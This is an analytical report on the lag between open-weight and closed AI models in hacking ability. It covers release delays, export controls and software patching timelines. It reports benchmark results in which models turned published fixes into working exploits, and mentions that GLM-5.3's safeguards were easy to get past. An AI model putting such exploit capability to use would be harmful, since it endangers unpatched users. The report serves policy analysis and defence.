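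It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed for hacking. On the public and private benchmarks in the table, however, it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading company finds a new way to train models and jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did and catch up. This is a plausible way to reconcile such results, because whether the lag seems to grow or shrink would depend on where in the cycle one starts measuring.

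Their claim that open models take half as long to catch up in each new period is less convincing. Open models needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the current period they needed 4.8 months in one case and 6 in the other. Only the first is close to half, and three periods are too few to establish a trend. The gap also closed completely in mid-2024, when Epoch rated Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B level with the best closed model, and reopened that September when OpenAI released o1-mini.

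These figures go out of date quickly. Mozilla reports that the gap on Epoch's general index was down to five points on 1 September 2026. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The record in April had been about 159, so the closed frontier had been rising at roughly twice its earlier pace. This comparison is approximate because Epoch adjusts old scores as new results come in. Unless open developers sped up as much, the gap is probably wider than it was in September.

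An ability takes longer to reach a hobbyist's gaming computer than a server that a criminal could rent. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. *Open-weight models*, Epoch's running list of its research on the subject, has no newer estimate. Mozilla's figures for September 2026 are a partial update. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best model that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor was 23 points below. Those processors aren't all consumer products, and Mozilla doesn't convert the points into months.

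### Why the estimates disagree

Open models lag further behind closed ones on private benchmarks than on public ones, which suggests that open developers train their models to do well on familiar tests. If so, public benchmarks understate the lag. Epoch acknowledges that its general index has this problem.

According to Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, the leading American companies pay very high prices for training environments, which are practice tasks that a computer can score automatically. Sellers later offer the same environments at a steep discount to the companies that follow, many of them Chinese. Open models therefore catch up fastest on tasks that are easy to turn into exercises, such as coding. Lambert expects them to struggle more with accounting, law and healthcare, where the data are private. He also thinks Chinese companies focus slightly more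 on benchmarks to look close behind, but he calls it naive to attribute their success to that alone.

Cloutier and colleagues preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work even though Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, scored higher on their combined benchmarks. This was partly because Anthropic had built better software around Fable. On Epoch's furniture test, in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA products, open models were about seven months behind closed ones. The result is informative because few developers are likely to have trained for the test.

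Private tests can instead overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. If the host has set up the model badly, the model scores lower than it should.

Results also depend on elicitation, the work of finding the prompts, tools and settings that make a model perform best. AISI made no special effort to do this with the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. This matters more for open models than for closed ones, because anyone can keep improving a downloaded model for years, including by retraining it. The lag measured at release can therefore be longer than the one defenders eventually face.

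Counting from release dates leaves out the time closed models spend inside the company before release. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. For Anthropic's Mythos model, Cloutier and colleagues put the time between the end of training and the release of Fable at only 114 days, even if training ended as early as mid-February 2026. If an open developer matches a closed model five months after its release, and the closed model existed for four months before its release, the ability took nine months to become freely available. The extra months help society only if the company warns people or gives some of them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

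Some developers may shorten the lag by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's. Lambert thinks people exaggerate the importance of distillation and overlook training environments.

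Experts also disagree about what distilled models lack. According to a White House memorandum of April 2026, such models appear to match the original only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. If distillation matters a great deal, the lag depends on when outsiders can first use the closed model, and keeping that model private would slow its imitators too.

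Sudden jumps in capability also make the lag hard to estimate, because it can only be measured once an open model has caught up. The July estimate therefore described how long open developers had taken to match the closed models of the previous winter. By July, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would repeat them. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in writing exploits, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of a June 2026 Epoch analysis. An open developer improving at its usual pace would have needed longer than usual to match it.

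### Equal general scores, unequal hacking ability

A general score can be a poor guide to a particular danger, as Kimi K3 illustrates. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. According to Mozilla, it scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, a test of working through a computer's command line, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure, open models had almost caught up with closed ones.

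The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes results on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into an attack. It earns credit for the stages it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine (arbitrary code execution).

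Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. An attacker needs that last stage to take over a computer, so the scores understate the practical difference.

The gap was smaller on "The Last Ones". Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. One success in ten is still worrying because an attacker can try again. However, a real network may have staff watching for intruders, and the test network had none.

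The institutes called their assessment preliminary. They could run only a few of their tests on Kimi K3, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions would give a criminal less help, so the gap in useful ability was smaller than the tests showed. The security company Irregular reached a similar judgement in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In its own tests, Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on the hardest set of challenges.

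Two open models can differ from each other as much as open and closed models do. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied at 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but on ExploitBench Kimi K3 scored 32%, while Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Different organisations ran the two ExploitBench tests, so the exact difference may be unreliable, but it is too large to ignore.

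The gap between open and closed models varies even within hacking. GLM-5.3 narrowly led closed models at finding known flaws but trailed at exploiting them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. A government that used general scores to decide when to worry would have worried too much about Kimi K3 in July and might have missed how different GLM-5.3 was in August. It would do better to measure the lag separately for each ability it fears.

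### Why open models keep catching up

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why abilities spread and yet the biggest spenders stay ahead. Suppose a developer spends an amount of money $i$ on computing power for training. The price of hardware determines how many operations $b$ the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs:

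$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i).$$

Pilz and colleagues call $f_c$ compute efficiency. It improves as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. As a result, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), by Tucker and colleagues, which applied them to training data.

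The access effect can be very large. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Leaders also benefit, through the performance effect. While a smaller company uses cheaper computing to reproduce last year's model, the leader uses it to build a better one, so dangerous abilities will usually appear first in the models of the largest spenders. The lead shrinks if an ability has a ceiling, because the leader can't improve much further and the others can catch up.

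Falling costs give a rough idea of how long a company with less money should take to catch up with the leader. The computing power available for a given price doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the operations needed for image recognition about every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of a fixed level of performance about every six and a half months. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget would need a little over three halvings, or about 22 months, to match the leader's current performance.

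Open developers have reduced the compute needed to match closed models much faster than past progress in image algorithms would predict. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. They scored 150.0 and 148.2 on the general index, a difference within the margin of error. If better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, as they did for image models, they alone would have taken more than two and a half years to produce that saving. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and algorithms for language models may improve faster than those for images did. But part of the difference probably comes from imitation. A follower already knows that an approach works, can buy training environments cheaply and may be able to distil the leader's model.

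Until a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone else who wants the model's abilities has to pay for training, even if the price is falling. Afterwards they need only enough computing power to run the model. The number of people with those abilities can therefore rise suddenly on the day of release, even though the underlying costs change gradually. This is why the release date matters so much to the argument for giving society time to adapt.

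### Why the lag is not the adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer starts when people know that an ability is coming, which may be well before any model has it. Harm may also become widespread only some time after the weights appear. If $W$ is the warning before the first closed model has the ability, $L$ the open-closed lag, and $U$ the time between the release of the weights and widespread misuse, then the time available before serious harm is roughly

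$$T = W + L + U.$$

The estimates above include only $L$. The warning can come from a forecast or an official statement. In June 2026, about two months before the release of GLM-5.3, the Five Eyes warned of a dramatic acceleration within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that political infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. A warning adds to $W$ even if nobody acts on it, but people who ignore it have only the remaining months to prepare.

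A sudden jump can reduce $W$ to almost nothing. Someone extrapolating the trend in exploit writing at the start of 2026 would have expected an ability like Mythos Preview's about seven months later than it arrived. Anthropic predicted the next stage better. Fasano and colleagues explain that it expected other developers to match the model eventually.

Estimating $U$ is hard because criminals rarely disclose which model they used. They have to find hardware, learn to use the model and build tools around it, which may take days for an experienced group and months for others. Some are already experimenting. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reports. One attack is not widespread misuse, but it suggests that defenders shouldn't count on a long delay between a model's release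 and its misuse. $U$ could even be negative if many attackers get past a closed model's safeguards or steal its weights before any open equivalent exists.

The three periods also suit different kinds of work. A hospital can replace old equipment and rehearse working without its computers as soon as it has a credible forecast. A software company can't search its own code with the new model until that model exists and the developer gives it access, so it has to do most of this work during the lag. Users can keep installing updates after the weights are released, but at greater risk.

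Suppose a forecast comes six months before a closed model gains some ability, an open model gains it five months later, and misuse takes another two months to spread. The hospital has 13 months to prepare if it acts on the forecast, and seven if it waits until the closed model demonstrates the ability. The software company has about five months before attackers can download a comparable model, and possibly fewer if it isn't among the first to get access to the closed one.

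## How much time does holding back a model add?

A developer who keeps the weights of a finished model private lengthens the open-closed lag only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. The effective delay is therefore the smaller of two periods, both counted from the day the developer could first have published:

$$E = \min(D, S)$$

Here $D$ is the delay the developer announces and $S$ is the time until another open model has the same ability. A six-month delay adds only six weeks if a rival releases an equivalent open model after six weeks.

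### An example with three developers

Suppose that on day 0, developer A finishes a model that can write working exploits. Developer B will finish a comparable open model on day 60, and developer C on day 150. Each will release its model as soon as it is finished unless it agrees to wait until day 180.

| Who waits until day 180 | First open release | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A, on day 0 | None |
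| A | B, on day 60 | 60 days |
| A and B | C, on day 150 | 150 days |
| A, B and C | All three, on day 180 | 180 days |
| B and C | A, on day 0 | None |

If A waits alone, it adds 60 days of delay, then loses users to B for another 120 days without protecting anyone. A can avoid that loss by promising to wait until day 180 or until a rival publishes, whichever comes first. B adds 90 days by waiting, but only if A also waits, so B has a reason to wait only when it trusts A. C adds 30 days by waiting, but only once A and B have both agreed to wait. Anyone trying to lengthen the delay should talk first to whoever is likely to publish next.

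In practice A doesn't know when its rivals will finish. Suppose that three rivals would each match the model after six months on average, independently and at a constant rate, as in Commey's formula. The first match then arrives after two months on average, a rate of λ = 0.5 per month, and holding the weights for τ months gives an expected effective delay of

$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda\tau}}{\lambda}.$$

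A six-month hold gives society an average of 1.9 more months to adapt, and a twelve-month hold adds only about three days to that. If one rival developer joins the six-month hold, the average rises to 2.6 months, and if two join, to 3.8. Lengthening the hold therefore soon stops adding much time, while recruiting another developer still helps. The inputs behind these figures are invented, but this pattern doesn't depend much on them.

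### GPT-2 and gpt-oss

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt with GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text. In February 2019 it announced the model and published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It published the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November. OpenAI said it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Before releasing the full model, it shared it with selected researchers, including groups at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. They studied how believable readers found its text and whether extremists could retrain it to write propaganda.

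On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, young computer scientists from Brown University, published their own copy of GPT-2 at its full size. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI held back its largest model for 264 days, but if the copy was as good, the delay was effectively 189 days. OpenAI released its own model 75 days after the copy and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is weak evidence that the delay worked, because criminals may have had little use for GPT-2.

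OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for a much shorter time. On 11 July 2025, Altman announced that the release planned for the following week would be postponed for safety tests, and gave no new date. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, about three weeks late, and the public had no access to the model before then. OpenAI released it once the versions it had fine-tuned for harm stayed below its threshold.

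OpenAI also compared those versions with open models from other companies. On most of the biological tests, at least one of these models already scored nearly as well. Moonshot had released one of them, Kimi K2, on the day Altman announced the postponement. The effective delay for biology was therefore close to zero, and OpenAI counted the existing models as a reason that publishing its own would add little danger. The three weeks of testing were still worthwhile, because nobody could have known the result beforehand.

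### GLM-5.3

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was skilled at hacking. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), this skill "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the last stage of training. Z.ai launched the model on 14 August 2026 and promised to release the weights in two weeks, after a safety evaluation and some work to strengthen the model. Z.ai wanted to limit the model's potential for attack while keeping its value for defence, Yang Liang (杨亮) reported in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (2026).

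All subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan had access to the model from the first day of those two weeks, alongside its selected security partners, according to Yang. Several other companies' programming tools also offered it as an early trial. Subscriptions started at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A criminal could have paid for access on 14 August, and Anthropic's testers found the model's safeguards easy to get past. But Z.ai could still watch for abuse and close accounts. The delay postponed unmonitored use and retraining much more than it postponed access.

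Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on schedule on the evening of 28 August, according to IT Home (IT之家), in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The company had set the length of the delay before it knew the evaluation's results. The model's licence requires a security review only for organisations with an annual turnover above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service, so the requirement applies to some large cloud companies but not to criminals. The model card later showed 410,074 downloads in a month, as well as 37 compressed versions and three retrained versions made by other people.

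Two days before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, without announcing a delay. Flash has 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3. People had already been using it through an interface under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who made it. Holding back GLM-5.3 but not Flash makes sense only if Flash is much weaker at hacking. If Flash is nearly as good, the effective delay for GLM-5.3 was 12 days instead of 14.

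The delay also mattered more for some hacking skills than for others. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, only slightly above the 80.0% scored by Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, and the 83.3% scored by a 13 August version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Withholding GLM-5.3 therefore did very little to delay public access to that skill. Its lead in writing exploits was much larger. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-writing tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 with a two-hour limit on each, and Kimi K3 solved 36. No open model had offered the same ability, so nearly all of the two weeks was added time.

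Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 143 days before Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights. Z.ai's delay accounts for 14 of those days, or about a tenth. The other 129 passed before Z.ai had a model ready to launch. Even a tenth overstates the delay's share, because GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models at writing exploits. An open model that matched them would have taken longer, so a two-week wait would have been a smaller part of the total.

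A fortnight was also close to normal commercial practice. Moonshot planned a gap of 11 days between announcing Kimi K3 and publishing its weights.

Holding back GLM-5.3 for six months would probably have given society less than six months of extra time to adapt. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 in July and GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 in August, so each of the first two lost its lead within about two months. The last jump was the largest, so rivals might have needed longer to match it. But Z.ai built GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, and anyone could already download GLM-5.2. Repeating that training would take many practice tasks and a lot of computing power, but it would not require a new base model.

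### Getting open developers to wait together

Open developers have commercial reasons to publish quickly. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now" for people to use the company's models. Uren (2026) cites the remark in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* when explaining that Chinese companies give their weights away to contribute to research and win acceptance overseas. A little-known company that waits while a rival publishes may lose foreign users for good.

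An agreement to wait would be easy to monitor, since everyone can see when weights appear online. Enforcing it would be harder, because publishing early permanently ends the wait for that ability, whereas a developer that breaks a pricing agreement can raise its prices again. Rivals who coordinate their release dates might also break competition law.

Closed developers that pause alone also risk being overtaken. CyberScoop reports that Amodei hopes Anthropic's six-week delay will push other companies towards a larger halt, but he also suggested that Anthropic would not hold back while competitors passed it. He would prefer legislation that lets a federal body decide when companies must pause training. A pause that bound only American companies would delay the next dangerous ability, which would give people more warning, but it would also let open developers elsewhere catch up, shortening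 the lag between closed and open models.

The American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Release dates would be hard for them to discuss, because American companies gain customers whenever Chinese models are delayed.

### Slowing the followers

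Since 129 of the 143 days came from the technical lag, lengthening that lag might help more than asking developers for restraint, and it wouldn't require their consent. The two obvious ways for governments to try this are making closed models harder to copy and making chips harder to buy.

In July 2026, when the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. American companies need a licence to supply a foreign organisation on the Entity List. The threat might deter some copying, but nobody has established how much copying contributes to a model's performance. Uren quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who did not think distillation could explain the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Ball's view is more persuasive because OpenAI would benefit from a crackdown. If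 he is right, stopping all distillation would lengthen the lag by less than the White House seems to expect.

A closed developer can limit distillation without any government by checking identities, restricting suspicious accounts or selling access later.

Chip restrictions have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, according to AsiaOne, although Chinese companies are finding ways around them. The restrictions work slowly and broadly. A chip shortage can delay every large training run a company plans for the next year, but a government can't use it to postpone one ability by three months. GLM-5.3 also shows that a company can make a large jump with a base model it already has. Further training needs chips too, but Z.ai had enough to more than double its ExploitBench score in about two months.

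### American rules leave open models out

The US government has shown that it can stop access to a closed model almost at once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Such an order would not work on published weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

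The administration's main arrangement for dangerous models is less strict and does not cover open ones. A June executive order told national security agencies to create classified tests for models capable of sophisticated cyberattacks. Under the voluntary framework that followed, the government can test a qualifying model for up to 30 days before its wider release. In early August the White House told major developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. On the same day Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted American open models to become the world's first choice. He thought traditional regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours.

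The White House does not plan to publish its AI framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the text rules out interpreting it as a restriction on open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because it depends on developers choosing to cooperate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

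The 30 days can even shorten the measured lag between the closed and open releases. If a company finishes a closed model on 1 March but waits until 31 March for the government's tests instead of selling it at once, and a Chinese open model matches it on 1 August either way, the lag falls from five months to four. Officials gain a month to study the danger, but hospitals and software makers outside the testing programme have a month less to use the better model before the open one arrives. The wait delays the open model only if its developer depends on distillation.

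The US government has considered other measures against Chinese models. One would have let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department considered using the Entity List, and security agencies considered advising people not to use the models. These measures could reduce American dependence on Chinese software, but they apply to use inside the United States and would not stop a criminal abroad from downloading the weights on the day they are released.

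The law had not clearly become stricter by the end of November, when Amodei was still asking for legislation to authorise pauses. But Democrats won a majority in the House of Representatives that month, and CyberScoop reports that their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a top priority.

### China's export catalogue

The Chinese government could do more than the US government to change when open models appear, because Chinese companies make most of the best ones. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked with companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Uren expected the steady supply of powerful open models to end before long, because he thought the Chinese government would not stay comfortable with companies publishing dangerous models whose safeguards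 anyone could remove.

The rules that followed were much milder. On 16 October China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. They took comments until 15 November. From the announcement until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting anything on the draft list. The proposal exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers.

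China's draft export controls would cover a large model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, if it had more than two trillion weights, or if it ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Stan (2026) attributes these thresholds to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. GLM-5.3 is far below the size limit, but it might rank in the top ten. The draft would also ban exporting any large model trained on what China classifies as "core data".

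A controlled model can still be released quickly. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (CCTV News 央视新闻, 2026) that companies publishing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, so they could in effect report a release and go ahead. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration within about a week. MiniMax's registration covered unreleased models as well as recent ones, according to *MINIMAX* (Yicai 第一财经, 2026). So the procedure adds days to a first release and possibly nothing to later ones.

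The draft is stricter about hacking. It would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict the export of AI technology for finding vulnerabilities. Officials would have to decide which category covers a general model like GLM-5.3. Z.ai could presumably publish it under an automatic licence if they treated it as a tool for finding vulnerabilities, but could not publish it at all if they treated it as a generator of malicious code. Neither category provides for delaying release by a few months while people repair their software.

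The Chinese government could create such a wait by taking longer to license selected open models. A single decision would bind DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax, which would struggle to coordinate a delay themselves. How much time this added would depend on how close the best open developer outside China was to matching the Chinese models. The Trump administration is trying to make American open models competitive, and the closer they come to the Chinese ones, the less time China could add by acting alone.

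## What can computer security achieve in months?

AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, and Barry estimates six or seven. Delaying a model's open release might add weeks or months to that gap. Defenders can find and repair many software flaws in that time. Installing the repairs on everyone's machines takes longer, and replacing old equipment or changing the internet's cryptography takes years.

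### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A software flaw endangers a user until someone finds it, someone writes a fix, the maker releases the fix in a new version, and the user installs that version.

Finding flaws has become quick. Fasano and colleagues credit defenders with early access to Mythos Preview with finding more than 10,000 in about five months, or over 60 a day.

It is harder to say how long a fix takes to write, because outsiders usually see only the finished code. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox through an unpublished flaw, which they reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it in the version released on 27 October 2026. Z.ai had launched the model on 14 August, so the fix took less than 11 weeks to write, even counting the time needed to find and report the flaw and release the new version. Smaller projects can struggle even to read the reports they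 receive. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites two programmes for reporting flaws that shut down under their backlog, HackerOne's IBB and the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

A finished fix then waits for a release. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 Firefox fixes and found a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and reaching users in a new version. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly, and Google also updates Chrome weekly. Microsoft releases most Windows fixes once a month but makes exceptions for the most urgent. If a fix is equally likely to be ready on any day, it waits three or four days on average for a weekly release and about 15 for a monthly one.

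Installation times vary the most. Firefox downloads its own updates and needs only a restart. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates an organisation's computers, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of them and forces a restart on day 11. Many organisations are much slower.

### How long organisations take to patch

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have already used. Organisations have strong reason to fix these first. For its 2026 report on data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with them. CyberScoop reports that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations completely fixed 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38%.

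The breaches in the report happened between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, so repair was already slowing before Mythos Preview existed. During that period, software flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the report's 19-year history.

The security company Qualys gave Verizon over a billion repair records, which count each flaw once for every machine that has it. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of these instances were still unrepaired 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. About 9% had no prospect of being repaired soon.

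Qualys also gives a median of nine days between detecting an instance and closing it, which looks hard to square with Verizon's 43. A likely explanation is that an organisation hasn't fully patched a flaw until it has fixed the last affected machine. Suppose each machine has an even chance of getting the fix in any nine-day period, independently of the others. The chance that all $n$ machines have it after 43 days is

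$$\left(1-2^{-43/9}\right)^n,$$

which is about one half when $n = 19$. So a firm with only 19 affected machines would typically take 43 days, even though it fixed half of them within nine. Real repairs are more uneven than this. At that steady rate only 12% of instances would still be open after 28 days, about a third of what Qualys found, although Qualys counts the 28 days from CISA's listing and the nine from detection.

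Organisations closed more instances in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the total linked to CISA's list had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. They also fixed 63.7 million instances before CISA listed the flaws, 30% more than the year before, yet this early work covered a smaller share of the total (12.1%, down from 16.6%). Some of the growth in the total may be due to Qualys monitoring more machines. Abbasi concludes that hiring more staff or buying more of the usual tools can't close the gap, and recommends automatic repair. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its figures don't independently confirm Verizon's, because Verizon used them. The figures still suggest that time alone won't help an organisation whose backlog is growing.

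### The slowest step sets the limit

For any one flaw, the time until a user is safe is the sum of the steps:

$$T = t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{write}} + t_{\text{ship}} + t_{\text{install}}.$$

Suppose finding a flaw takes one day, writing the fix takes 14 and shipping it takes seven, and treat Verizon's 43 days as the time to install it. The total is 65 days. A model that found the flaw instantly would reduce the total to 64 days. An organisation that installed the fix in 11 days, as a Windows Autopatch customer might, would reduce the total from 65 days to 33.

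Suppliers can also send fixes faster than an organisation can install them. If a hospital's staff can test and install 40 fixes a month and its suppliers send 60, the backlog grows by 20 a month. If AI helps the suppliers find more flaws and they start sending 120, the backlog grows by 80 a month. The hospital is no safer from the flaws it hasn't fixed, though its staff can install the most urgent fixes first.

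Browsers avoid much of this, because one update can fix hundreds of flaws and the user only has to restart once. Finding flaws faster therefore helps most in software that updates itself, and much less where someone has to test each change before installing it.

### How published fixes help attackers

A fix changes the code where the flaw was, so comparing the old and new versions gives a good clue to the flaw's location. Attackers can still exploit the flaw on every machine that hasn't been updated. The patch gap is the time between the fix becoming visible and users having it. Security researchers call a publicly known flaw an N-day, as opposed to a zero-day, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

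Defenders used to have weeks to install a fix, because a skilled person needed a long time to work out an attack from it. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. An organisation that took 43 days to patch would have been protected about two weeks before WannaCry struck.

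Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much AI shortens the attacker's work. They gave six models the code changes for the 18 Firefox fixes, all in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, along with copies of the program from before and after each fix. The models had no internet access, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards on its public models. First, a model had to use the flaw to crash the old version without crashing the repaired one. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11 and the older Opus 4.5 for two.

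The models then had to produce working exploits. Mythos Preview made eight in about 12 hours. It finished the first in just under an hour, when the Firefox release containing the fix would still have been 18 days away. Opus 4.8 made two. These tests used the JavaScript engine by itself, and a real attack would also have to get past the rest of the browser and reach a victim unnoticed.

The second half of the study covered 21 flaws in the core of Windows, for which attackers don't have the source code. Mythos Preview used 18 of them to crash the system and eight to take complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. No other model gained complete control. Microsoft had rated attacks on 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely, but Mythos Preview used 13 of those to crash the system and one to take control. This is a problem for the overstretched hospital, which may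 rely on such ratings to decide which fixes can wait.

Epoch AI then tried something similar with an open model, GLM-5.3, and the whole browser. Its full report, dated 29 October, covers six versions, from Firefox 156.0 to 158.0.1 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). Ament and colleagues gave the model up to 48 hours and only information that was public when each version came out. The model had to build a web page that would take a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. No provider's safeguards stopped the model, and it succeeded against all six versions for about $1,000 of computing each. The quickest success took 12 hours.

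The $1,000 excludes preparation and preliminary tests, which brought Epoch's total spending on Firefox to more than $100,000. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that work. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on the unpublished flaw that Mozilla has now repaired, so repeating them should be harder. Epoch spent a similar amount on Chrome, and GLM-5.3 didn't succeed, though a better model or better instructions might.

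Even so, the Firefox result is troubling, because Firefox is close to the best case for defenders. On Mozilla's faster schedule, each of the six versions was still current for about a week, so an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has several days to use it.

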